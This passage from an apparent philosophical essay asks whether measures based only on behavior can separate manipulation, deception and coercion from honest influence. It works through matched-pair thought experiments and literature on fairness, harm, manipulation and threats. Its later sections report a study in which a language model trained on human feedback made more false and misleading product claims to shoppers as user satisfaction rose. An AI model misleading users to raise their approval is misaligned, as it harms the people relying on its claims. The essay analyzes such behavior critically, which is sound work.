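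Hardt, Price and Srebro found a similar limit in research on algorithmic fairness. Their paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), calls a fairness criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of a person's score, group and actual outcome. For a lender, the score would be the applicant's credit score, and the outcome would be whether the applicant repays. The paper constructs two scenarios that seem to differ in fairness but that no oblivious criterion can tell apart.

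In what we can call the profiling scenario, a lender scores applicants from two groups, one in which 88 percent repay and one in which 12 percent do. The lender also sees each applicant's financial record, which is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score starts with a number based on the record, then adds one point for the first group or subtracts one for the second. Two applicants with identical records therefore score two points apart if they belong to different groups.

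In the wealth scenario, repayment depends only on how wealthy the applicant is, but one group is wealthier on average. The most accurate score is the applicant's wealth. Hardt and colleagues say that using this score doesn't seem directly discriminatory.

To make the statistics match, they started from the scores in the profiling scenario. Within each group, these form two overlapping bell curves, one for people who repay and one for people who don't. They gave wealth the same distribution as the score within each group, and let the chance of repayment rise with wealth exactly as it rises with the score in the profiling scenario. An applicant with a score of 1.5, for example, repays with a probability of about 95 percent in either scenario. The joint distribution of score, group and repayment is identical in the two scenarios, so every oblivious criterion has the same result in both.

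Their own criterion, equalized odds, is one example. It requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups among people who repay, and also among people who don't. In both scenarios, the most accurate score fails this test, and correcting it means subtracting a point from one group's scores and adding a point to the other's. This correction removes the adjustment for group membership in the profiling scenario but introduces one in the wealth scenario.

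The argument has the same form as the proof about matched pairs. Two situations supply the same input, so every test that uses only that input treats them alike. The fairness result is in one way more striking, because an oblivious criterion can use not only behavior but also whether the applicant repaid, which is a bit like knowing whether the bridge held. Hardt and colleagues also show that adding other data about the applicants, such as their financial records and wealth, doesn't help much unless someone knows what the data mean or what caused what. An auditor who collected more data about the walkers could have the same problem.

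However, the two lenders differ in how the score comes about, and someone who could inspect the lender's formula and trace its inputs could find that difference. The two signs affect the walker in exactly the same way, so even a complete account of how she reads a sign and decides wouldn't show which innkeeper was honest. The moral difference between the lenders is also easier to dispute, since the gap in wealth may itself result from past discrimination.

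Hardt and colleagues still recommend oblivious tests for finding possible problems to investigate, but warn against treating them as proof that a system is fair or unfair. They applied their criteria to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cutoff for everyone, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify for a loan than their white or Asian counterparts. This result is a good reason to look into the gap, though it doesn't establish the cause.

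Adding information about causes doesn't guarantee a good criterion either. *Causal conceptions of fairness and their consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that one prominent causal definition of fairness would require a college to admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of academic qualifications.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give a medical example in *Counterfactual harm*. A disease kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent. A risky treatment cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent, who are allergic to it, so its recovery rate is also 80 percent.

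Richens and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the patient dies after treatment but would have recovered without it. They assume that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated. Out of 100 patients, the treatments then have these effects:

| | Gentle treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only because of it | 30 | 40 |
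| Die only because of it | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without it | 20 | 10 |

In both columns, 80 patients recover with the treatment and 50 recover without it, so Dahl's M would be 0.3 for each. But the gentle treatment harms nobody, while the risky one kills ten patients who would have lived without it.

A clinical trial can't reveal this by comparing recovery rates, because nobody observes how the same patient would have fared both with and without the treatment. If we know only that 50 percent recover without a treatment and 80 percent recover with it, the share of patients who die because of it could be anything from 0 to 20 percent. The 10 percent figure for the risky treatment depends on the assumption about the allergy.

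A hospital could try to solve the problem by counting a death after the risky treatment as worse than a death after the gentle one. This works as long as the treatments stay the same. If a change in manufacturing swapped their side effects, both recovery rates would still be 80 percent, but the penalty would now favor the treatment that kills people. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that scores a decision only by the situation, the action and the outcome. Under fairly weak conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make such an objective favor a needlessly harmful action. The inspector's rule about alarming signs has a similar weakness, since it also relies on a pattern that can change.

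The medical example carries over to influence. With the sign, the share of walkers who turn back rises from 20 to 90 percent. The sign may have turned back 70 walkers in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, or it may have turned back 80 and provoked another ten, who would otherwise have turned back, into walking on. Both possibilities have the same P and Q, so no behavior-only measure can separate them.

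Even this additional knowledge would not distinguish the two innkeepers, though. If we knew what every walker would do with and without the sign, we would know exactly whom the sign had affected, but the list would be the same for the honest innkeeper and the lying one. The missing fact in the medical case is about how the patients respond, while at the bridge it is about the bridge or what the innkeeper believes.

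Researchers also dispute whether the two treatments differ in how harmful they are. Richens and colleagues discuss a rival causal definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues, under which the gentle treatment is harmful too, because some patients who die after it would have survived with the risky one. Under the same independence assumption, this is true of 16 patients in 100. Richens and colleagues object that doctors normally describe such a treatment as less effective for those patients, not as harmful to them.

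Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, reject this whole way of comparing treatments. They describe an imaginary trial of tuberculosis drugs and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

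Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. The same holds for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the less harmful option would end up with the worst one by her own standard. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which are 3.5 for all three options.

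This objection applies most directly to definitions that count how many patients are harmed. Richens and colleagues also consider how much each patient loses. If they compare every treatment with the same default, each treatment gets a single score, so the ranking can't go in a circle. But Sawant and Stensrud's alternative needs only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. If survival is all that matters, the gentle and risky treatments are equally good by this standard, so the medical example no longer contains a moral difference that a measure could fail to detect.

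This objection is weaker against the pair of signs. Sawant and Stensrud still judge a treatment by what happens to the patients, and true and false warnings usually differ by that standard too. Turning back saves a walker from a fall if the bridge is rotten, but if it is sound she only loses her walk.

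## What makes the two members of a pair morally different?

The proof about matched pairs assumes that the two acts differ morally but doesn't explain why. Some philosophers attribute the difference to how the influence affects the target's thinking. Others attribute it to what the influencer believes or intends, or to what he owes the target. Someone who judges acts only by their results has a reason to deny that the two acts differ morally in all four pairs.

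### Deception

Under Goodin's test, an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the target's putative will. This distinguishes the two signs at the bridge well. The lying innkeeper gives walkers a false belief, and most of those who turn back would otherwise have walked on. The honest innkeeper changes just as many minds without deceiving anyone, so his sign is not manipulative under the test.

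A guilt trip is harder for Goodin to explain. Suppose a mother tells her grown son that she will be alone over the holidays if he goes skiing, and brings it up every day until he cancels the trip. Many people would call this manipulative, although everything she told him is true.

Noggle raises the same problem with the Daisy ad, a commercial from the 1964 US presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Writers often treat the ad as a textbook case of manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

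### Hidden influence

In 1981, the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as covert. On his account, the target either doesn't know how the manipulator is affecting her choice or doesn't understand it. The manipulator must also change what she chooses or why she chooses it, and must limit or structure her alternatives, for example by withholding information. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a simpler version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

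Their definition works well for influence that misleads people with true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. A surgeon who mentions only the survival rate to get a patient's consent influences him in a way he probably won't notice.

However, the guilt trip isn't hidden. The son knows that his mother is trying to influence him, and he knows what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation makes the same objection using the examples of nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice.

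One could reply that the manipulator hides his intention rather than the influence. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits the lying innkeeper well, since his sign is in plain view and only his wish to sell lunches is secret, but it doesn't fit the mother, or a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny his intentions. According to the encyclopedia, though, it is doubtful that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the person could deny what he is after.

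### Bypassed reason

Many people think of manipulation as bypassing someone's reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a message that nobody consciously sees makes the audience buy a drink. (Real subliminal advertising is probably much less effective.) On this view, manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion, which works by giving the target reasons to consider.

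If we take "bypassing" literally, though, hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies. The son may think about his mother's holiday for a week before he cancels his trip. We could loosen the definition to cover any influence that isn't rational. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions suggests something similar. But the definition would then include dressing up for a job interview and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which don't seem manipulative even if they contain no new information.

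The two signs are a more serious problem for this approach. At both, the walker reads the same words, believes them and decides the far bank isn't worth the risk. If the lie bypassed her reason, the true warning would bypass it too. So a definition that looks only at what happens in the target's mind can't separate the two signs, for the same reason a behavior-only measure can't.

Massimo Renzo's account avoids this problem. He thinks a manipulator uses the target's ability to reason against her, by interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she actually has. The lying innkeeper depends on walkers who reason well, since someone who ignored danger signs wouldn't stop for lunch. A walker thinks the same way at both signs, but whether she has a good reason to turn back depends on the state of the bridge, and she has one only at the honest sign.

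### Faulty mental states

In Noggle's broader 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. Under those ideals, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Lying is therefore only one kind of manipulation.

This account explains the guilt trip better than the others do. The mother tries to make her son feel guiltier than he should about a week of skiing. If he had promised to spend the holidays with her, his guilt would be appropriate, and she could use the same words just to remind him of his promise. On this account, the Daisy ad is manipulative if it made viewers more afraid of Goldwater than the facts justified.

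Nagging is still a difficult case because a father who buys his son a phone to get some peace may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. In 2025, Noggle therefore extended his account to cover mistakes in general, including akratic choices, in which people act against their own better judgment. He now thinks manipulative pressure works by getting the target to make an akratic choice.

The extended account fits the two game players well, because the same reminder leads the man to act against his own judgment but keeps the woman from making a mistake.

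According to the encyclopedia, it is an open question whether pressure works through akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. The father might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The player may have changed his mind about quitting when he saw the reminder, rather than acted against his judgment. Watching him turn around doesn't show which happened.

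Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argues that it is connected to features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to find the specific feature of an influence that people complain about and ask whether it is a problem. Barnhill's approach is enough for the matched pairs, since we only need to know what separates the two acts, not whether one of them should be called "manipulation".

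### What the target would accept

Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, applies this practical approach to medicine and health policy. She drops the word "manipulation" and separates influence that bypasses reasoning, such as a default option, from influence that counters it, such as social pressure. She argues that neither kind necessarily violates a person's autonomy. In judging whether an influence does, she considers whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and what the person thinks, or would think, of being influenced that way. She also considers the relationship between the two people, including what the target can reasonably expect from the influencer.

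Both players know that the company is reminding them and why, and neither loses any options. But the woman asked for the reminder, while the man told the company he wanted to quit. The two cases therefore differ in the players' attitudes to the reminder and in what each player could expect from the company after writing to it.

Serving each player's aims wouldn't be enough for the company. Suppose a friend tells the man that the game's servers are down, so that he will keep walking. The friend helps him keep his resolution, but by lying to him. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation seems right on balance, but it would still have been better to find an honest way. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that something counts against it even if other considerations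 outweigh it.

Followers of Immanuel Kant explain what is wrong with manipulation and coercion in terms of autonomy. Christine Korsgaard, quoted in Mahon's *Why deception is worse than coercion* (2024), holds that force and lies are wrong because the target doesn't get to decide whether to contribute to the other person's end. Sarah Buss objects that manipulation typically leaves the choice to the target and depends on the target making one. One reply is that a walker with false information about the bridge still makes a choice, but is less able to get what she wants by choosing.

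### Threats, offers and warnings

Nozick's account of coercion starts from the difference between a threat and an offer. In both, one person can say that he will do something if and only if the other acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life", but the company may be offering to save a patient.

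We can tell a threat from an offer by comparing the outcome the target likes less with a baseline. In this debate, "baseline" means how things would go for the target without the proposal, not how the target would behave. If the robber's victim keeps his money, he gets hurt. That leaves him worse off than usual, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't pay a travel agent gets no vacation, but she is no worse off than usual, so the agent is making an offer.

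A threat differs from a warning in the speaker's reason for doing what he says he will do, as with the employer who announces that he will close his business. By that standard, the teacher in Dahl's example threatens Jones if he would fail Jones only to punish him for not reading the book. But if Jones can't pass the exam without reading the book, the teacher would fail him anyway. According to the university handout on Nozick's essay, Nozick would then call the announcement a warning, even if the teacher makes it to get Jones to work. Critics may object that the teacher is still trying to change what Jones does.

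### What usually happens and what people owe each other

Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him the beating if he performs a task. If the slave refuses, he is beaten as usual, so the owner is making an offer compared with what usually happens. But the owner has no right to beat him, so if the baseline is what ought to happen, the proposal is a threat and the slave who performs the task is coerced.

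The proposal changes the slave's behavior by the same amount whether we call it a threat or an offer. More data wouldn't settle which it is either, because the two sides can agree on everything the owner and the slave have ever done and still disagree about which comparison matters.

Nozick solves this by using the baseline that the target prefers. The slave would prefer the baseline without a beating, so the proposal is a threat. The same rule has a stranger result in another of his examples, which *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. We can suppose that the dealer morally should not supply drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat.

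The university handout disputes this, because a baker who raises the price of bread isn't threatening his customers. Harry Frankfurt made a similar objection about a merchant, according to a companion handout on his essay. He proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out what the person making the proposal would contribute. The slave owner is making a threat because there would be no beating without him, while the dealer is making an offer because there would be no dose without him.

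Michael Gorr thinks that if preferences matter when the two baselines give different answers, they should matter all the time. But most people would prefer free electricity, and compared with getting it free, a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay is threatening them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention an odder case that Gorr accepts as coercion, in which Jones strongly disapproves of how much television Smith watches and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee.

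Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline instead. In his theory, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than she ought to be, often because it would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This theory handles the slave owner case easily, but it makes justified coercion hard to understand. Mahon gives the example of police officers who order a suspect to come out of his mobile home with his hands up. The suspect seems to be under the same kind of pressure as a traveler who hands his money to a highwayman, but the officers may not be violating anyone's rights. Choosing a baseline therefore partly means choosing whether to call the police order coercion, and Wertheimer himself thinks that different baselines suit different purposes.

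The ranger and the man with the club are an easier case, because the two baselines agree. People don't usually break walkers' legs on this path, and nobody has a right to. The man's message is a threat by either baseline, while the ranger isn't proposing to do anything.

### Why a threat wrongs its target

This does not explain why the man wrongs the walker when she turns back and he never touches her. Mitchell Berman's answer is that it is wrong to threaten to do something if doing it would be wrong. That explains why an employer may threaten to fire an employee who keeps coming in late, but may not threaten to beat him.

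Anderson thinks this answer misses what is special about threats. In his pickpocket example, the threatened act is wrong, but the threat mostly helps its target. A person can also describe a wrongful act without doing anything wrong. If someone warns you that a neighbor plans to beat you up, the warning may be a great favor, even though it puts you under a lot of pressure.

In Anderson's view, a threat is wrong because it uses power over the target. The man with the club can hurt the walker, and she knows what men with clubs have done to others. By threatening her, he takes away her option of crossing the bridge unharmed. The ranger takes no option away, because the rocks were already loose when he arrived. This explanation also covers the bluffer, who uses the same power as the man with the club.

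### Intentions and the lie that happens to be true

The pair with the lie that happens to be true is the hardest to explain. Both signs are true, and the only difference is what the innkeeper believes and is trying to do. People have long disputed whether a difference in belief or intention can make an act wrong. Catholic moral theology has long taught the doctrine of double effect, under which causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even if intending that harm would be wrong.

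Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked this idea in *Self-Defense* (1991). She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. It would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend by dropping the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. Thomson concluded that a bad intention reflects on the person and doesn't make the act impermissible. T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thinks intentions usually don't matter when we use a moral principle to decide what to do, only when we use it to criticize how someone else decided.

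Their view is convincing about motives. Suppose a third innkeeper knows the bridge is rotten, doesn't care who falls, and puts up the sign only to sell lunches. He isn't admirable, but walkers can hardly complain that he wronged them by telling the truth. So the liar's greed can't be the whole problem either.

We can also try Thomson's test on the liar. Suppose he asks someone who has just seen the rotten supports whether he may put up his sign. She would tell him to do it immediately, without needing to ask why. This suggests that the sign ought to be there whatever his intentions are. But after her answer he would know the bridge is unsafe, so his sign would no longer be a lie. The test therefore supports putting up the sign, but it doesn't show that he may tell people something he believes is false.

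Defenders of intention can add that whether a statement is a lie depends on what is in the speaker's mind, so a rule against lying can't ignore it. The walker also trusts that whoever put up the sign had some reason to think the bridge was unsafe. Lars Svendsen, whom Mahon quotes, argues that a liar directs another person's thoughts by his own will instead of by reality, even if that person ends up better off. This describes the lying innkeeper, who would have put up the same sign even if the bridge had been sound, while the sincere innkeeper would not have.

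Renzo's definition supports a more moderate conclusion. The innkeeper tries to make the walker act against her real reasons but fails because the bridge is rotten. He is a bit like a poisoner who accidentally gives his victim medicine. We would blame him for the attempt, but it isn't obvious that he has manipulated her, or that she has the same complaint as the victim of an ordinary lie. The case for a moral difference is therefore strong when we judge the innkeeper, but weaker when we consider what he did to the walker.

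Intentions are also a problem when nobody chose the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes an algorithm that tests notifications and keeps the ones that increase a targeted behavior. It could end up with notifications that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them. If manipulation requires an intention, the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Michael Klenk avoids this conclusion by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether his method shows the target any reasons to do what he wants. Another option is to blame designers who didn't take enough care. If the game company's software picked the timing of the reminder, either approach would let us criticize the company without showing that any employee meant to exploit the man who wants to quit.

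### If the results are the same

Someone who judges acts only by their results can accept that most of the pairs differ morally. The true sign saves some walkers from a fall, while the false one makes them miss a walk. The reminder gets the woman the reward she wanted for her daughter, while the man misses out on an afternoon away from the game.

The ranger and the man with the club also have different effects on how many walkers get hurt. Suppose half of the walkers who go on break a leg, on the rocks in the ranger's case and from the club in the man's. In both cases, 90 out of 100 walkers turn back, ten go on, and five break a leg. Without the ranger's warning, 80 would have gone on and 40 would have broken a leg, so he prevents 35 injuries. The man causes all five injuries in his case, since nobody would have been hurt without him.

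The lie that happens to be true is different. If the same walkers turn back from the same rotten bridge, eat the same lunch and never learn what the innkeeper believed, his lie leaves them no worse off. Someone who cares only about results can reasonably deny that the two signs differ morally. If that person is right, the signs aren't a matched pair and the proof doesn't apply to them.

We can resist this even without caring about intentions for their own sake. One way is to judge an act by the results the influencer should have expected. The liar had no evidence that the bridge was unsafe, so he should have expected his sign to spoil people's walks for nothing. Or we could count being deceived as bad for a person in itself. The walker is right about the bridge but still deceived about the innkeeper's honesty.

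Few philosophers think that harm to the target is the only thing that can make manipulation wrong. The encyclopedia notes that if it were, beneficial manipulation would never be even pro tanto wrong, which strikes most people as implausible. Mahon argues that deception is morally worse than coercion that does equal harm, though he says many philosophers assume the opposite. Both views imply that two acts can differ morally even when they do equal harm.

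But the proof holds even if only results matter, because it needs only one pair, and the true and false signs have very different results.

The table lists the fact that would morally separate the two members of each pair under each of the main accounts. A dash means the account doesn't separate them or wasn't meant for such cases.

| Account | True and false sign | Reminder for two players | Natural danger and threat | Lie that happens to be true | Is the fact in the target's behavior distribution? |
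|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Goodin) | Whether the innkeeper is deceiving walkers | – | – | What the innkeeper believes | No |
| Hidden intention (Belohrad) | What the innkeeper conceals | – | – | What the innkeeper conceals | No |
| Bypassed reason | – | Whether the deadline overrides the player's judgment | – | – | No |
| Faulty mental states and mistakes (Noggle) | Whether the walker's belief is false | Whether the player acts against his own judgment | – | Whether the innkeeper thinks her belief is false | No |
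| What the target would accept (Blumenthal-Barby) | – | What each player thinks of being reminded | – | – | No |
| Threats and warnings (Nozick) | – | – | Who would cause the injury, and why | – | No |
| Rights (Wertheimer) | – | – | Whether the speaker proposes to violate the walker's rights | – | No |
| Power (Anderson) | – | – | Whether the speaker creates the danger | – | No |
| Results | Whether the bridge would have held | Whether turning back is good for the player | Whether the message prevents or causes injuries | None, if the results are the same | No |

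## What changes when the measure also sees the facts the message is about?

The target's behavior doesn't reveal the facts that separate a matched pair, but some of them are easy to find elsewhere. For example, an auditor can inspect a bridge to find out whether it would have held. Once she adds the result to her data, the measure may receive different inputs for two acts even though the walkers behaved identically in both cases. If the inputs differ, the proof about matched pairs no longer applies.

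### Comparing what walkers do with the state of the bridge

Suppose one walker arrives at a bridge each day, and the bridge has an independent 50% chance of being unsafe that day. An honest speaker warns exactly when the bridge is unsafe. A fabricator never looks at the bridge and tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to warn. Walkers can't tell the two speakers apart, and we assume they never learn to ignore the fabricator. They turn back with probability 0.9 after a warning and 0.2 after silence.

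Over 1,000 days, we would expect the following:

| | Honest speaker | Fabricator |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge unsafe, walker turns back | 450 | 275 |
| Bridge unsafe, walker goes on | 50 | 225 |
| Bridge safe, walker turns back | 100 | 275 |
| Bridge safe, walker goes on | 400 | 225 |

In both columns, 550 walkers turn back, but 225 step onto an unsafe bridge in the fabricator's column and 50 in the honest speaker's.

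Mutual information between message and action doesn't reflect this difference. It is about 0.40 bits for both speakers, as it was for the signs at the footbridge, because each speaker warns half the time and walkers respond to both the same way.

We can instead measure the mutual information between the state of the bridge and the walker's action. The honest speaker's warnings always match the state, so knowing the state is equivalent to knowing the message, and the mutual information is again about 0.40 bits. The fabricator warns on half of the unsafe days and half of the safe days, so on either kind of day a walker turns back with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Knowing the state therefore doesn't help us predict the walker's action, and the mutual information is zero.

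If the auditor knows that a speaker is one of these two, she can inspect the bridge on 30 days, note what each day's walker does, and identify the speaker with less than a 5 percent chance of error. Watching more walkers doesn't help her identify the speaker unless she also inspects the bridge.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, use the mutual information between states and actions to measure how much a listener uses the information in a signal. Their model is a chain from state to signal to action. If the walker can learn about the bridge only from the message, her actions can't carry more information about the bridge than the message does (the data processing inequality).

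The chain has two links, and either can be missing. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls them positive signaling, where a message depends on what the speaker observes or intends to do, and positive listening, where the message changes what the listener does. The fabricator's walkers listen, but his messages depend only on a coin. A score of zero doesn't prove that anyone made things up, because the state of the bridge and the walkers' actions would also have zero mutual information if everyone ignored the honest speaker. A positive score doesn't prove that the speaker was honest either, because walkers who could see the damage for themselves would turn back more often on unsafe days whatever he said.

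The score also requires a fact that varies. In the original example with two signs, one bridge is always rotten and the other is always sound, so the mutual information between state and action is zero even for the honest innkeeper. To tell the signs apart, the auditor has to check whether each one is true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied a related measure to language models acting as a shopping assistant. The assistant answered questions about whether a product had a certain feature. The researchers controlled whether it knew that the product had the feature, knew that the product lacked it, or had no information either way. They then measured the association between these facts and the assistant's claims on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, the association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training on human feedback. The trained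 model claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9 percent of the cases where it didn't, up from 11.8 percent before training. User satisfaction, which the training rewarded, rose, so a developer who looked only at how users responded could have taken the change for an improvement.

### Whether this is still a measure of behavior

One could object that the proof defined behavior too narrowly. We usually describe behavior together with its circumstances. A driver who stops at red lights behaves differently from one who stops equally often but at random. Similarly, turning back from unsafe bridges is different behavior from turning back from any bridge, so the table above describes two distributions of behavior.

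However, unlike the driver, who can see the light, the walker can't see the rot. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent by its policy, which gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent might observe. The walkers have the same policy with both speakers, since all they observe is a warning or silence. Only the days on which they receive a warning differ, and those depend on the speaker.

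The mutual information between state and action is not a behavior-only measure by the definition used so far, because the target's behavior distributions with and without the warning don't determine it. Under a wider definition that includes the circumstances of each action, it would be a measure of behavior that can separate an honest speaker from a fabricator.

The proof applies to any two acts with the same inputs, so the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of definition. Adding the state of the bridge gives the honest speaker and the fabricator different inputs, but other pairs still have the same inputs.

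Including the facts also makes the measure harder to use. An observer has to inspect the bridge as well as count what people do, and for many messages there is nothing comparable to inspect. If a career adviser tells a student to study law, nobody can check by the end of the day whether the advice was right.

### A liar who is reliably wrong

Suppose another speaker knows the bridge well and wants people to get hurt, so he warns on exactly the days when the bridge is safe. Over 1,000 days, 400 walkers step onto an unsafe bridge, which is more than with the fabricator, and 450 turn back from a safe one. Yet the mutual information between the bridge's state and the walkers' actions is about 0.40 bits, the same as for the honest speaker.

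This happens because mutual information measures how well we can predict one variable from another, not whether the action suits the state. Similarly, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that the information a signal carries about the world stays the same whether the listener responds with the best possible action in every state or with the worst.

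The full table for this speaker differs from the honest speaker's, so the auditor can use it to tell them apart. For example, she can subtract the probability of turning back on safe days from the probability on unsafe days, which gives +0.7 for the honest speaker, 0 for the fabricator and −0.7 for the malicious one. This difference is Dahl's M with the state of the bridge in place of the influencer's act. To interpret its sign, the auditor has to assume something about the walkers' aims, namely that they want to avoid an unsafe bridge.

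Liang and colleagues faced the same problem with their "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 1 if the model's claims are unrelated to those probabilities. It is near 0 both when the model asserts the statements it rates as likely and when it systematically asserts the ones it rates as unlikely, so the researchers also check the correlation's sign.

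Even the full table can't always separate a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose a ranger warns walkers whenever an instrument detects rot in the bridge. The instrument never misses rot, but it gives a false alarm on half of the safe days. An innkeeper knows exactly when the bridge is safe, and he warns walkers on every unsafe day and, to sell lunches, on half of the safe days. With either speaker, walkers turn back with probability 0.9 on unsafe days and 0.55 on safe days, and the mutual information between state and action is 0.12 bits, so the ranger and the innkeeper are a matched pair for the new measure too.

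A high score doesn't show that speaker and listener want the same thing. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a game in which the two rank the listener's possible actions in opposite order in every state of the world. Yet at one equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, states and actions share 0.67 bits of information out of a possible 1.58. The speaker keeps some signals ambiguous, which makes it too risky for the listener to choose the action she would most like. He can therefore give her real information while steering her toward his own ends. Such games were rare in their random samples, and in this one the players share a second-best outcome that is nearly as good for each as their favorite.

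### True statements that mislead

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane, so they truthfully tell you about recent plane crashes.

The innkeeper could do something similar. Suppose the bridge's planks rest on a steel frame, so a loose plank rattles but isn't dangerous. A plank is loose on half of all days, and on exactly those days he puts up a sign that reads "Loose plank on bridge", without mentioning the frame. If walkers respond as they did to the other warnings, the mutual information between loose planks and actions is 0.40 bits, and the innkeeper scores as well as the honest speaker.

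An auditor who recorded whether the bridge was dangerous, instead of whether a plank was loose, would find no relation between the danger and what the walkers did. So she can catch this innkeeper, but only if she chooses the right fact. The sign is about the plank, but walkers care about the danger, and the data don't show which fact to record. Recording every fact about the bridge wouldn't solve this, because honest signs also leave out most of them. To decide which omissions are misleading, she needs to know what walkers conclude from the sign and what they care about.

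*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), an economic model of communication, treats lying and deception as separate quantities. Lying is the gap between what a speaker says and what the shared language prescribes. Deception is the gap between what the listener comes to believe and what the speaker privately expects to be true. If all the innkeepers along a path exaggerate how worn the bridges are, walkers may read "unsafe" as "a bit worn". An innkeeper who writes "unsafe" about a slightly worn bridge is lying without deceiving anyone. If he writes it about a rotten bridge, he is telling the truth, but walkers will underestimate the danger.

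In the model, a higher penalty for lying reduces exaggeration, but it also makes speakers stick to imperfect words, so listeners learn less. A higher penalty for deception makes messages more informative. Speakers exaggerate more, but listeners can predict this and correct for it. An enforcer can detect lying by comparing a message with the language, but to measure deception she also has to know what the speaker knew and what the listener believed.

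In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues estimated how much several kinds of misleading language reduced the value that users got from their choices. After training on human feedback, literally true but misleading statements were the most harmful kind, and their estimated effect had nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89. A language model labeled the language and agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time. But the raters often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading or empty language, so people may disagree about whether a message misleads even when they can read all of it and know the facts.

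### Threats that the speaker carries out

A threat can be truthful. Suppose the man with the club stands beyond the bridge on half of all days and stays home on the rest. When he is there, he tells each walker that he will break her leg if she crosses, and he breaks the leg of everyone who does. The ranger, on another path, warns walkers on exactly the days when loose rocks will break the leg of anyone who goes on.

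The relevant fact is whether going on leads to a broken leg. If walkers turn back with probability 0.9 after either message and 0.2 after silence, the tables for the two paths are identical, and both speakers score 0.40 bits. The man also scores higher if he carries out his threats. If he never hit anyone, going on would always be safe, and his score would be zero.

A measure of information predictably fails here. Carroll and colleagues explain that coercion relies on the victim rationally choosing the only acceptable option left, and doesn't impair the victim's ability to decide. The walker has an accurate belief about what will happen to her and acts on it sensibly. The measure leaves out the fact that the danger exists only because the man creates it.

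The measure could separate the man from the ranger if it also included the options that the target has left. As Anderson argues, only the man takes away the option of refusing safely. The auditor would need to know what each walker could have done if the speaker had not been there. This wouldn't help her with the lying innkeeper, though, because his sign leaves all of the walker's options open and only makes one of them look worse than it is.

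### One lie that happens to be true

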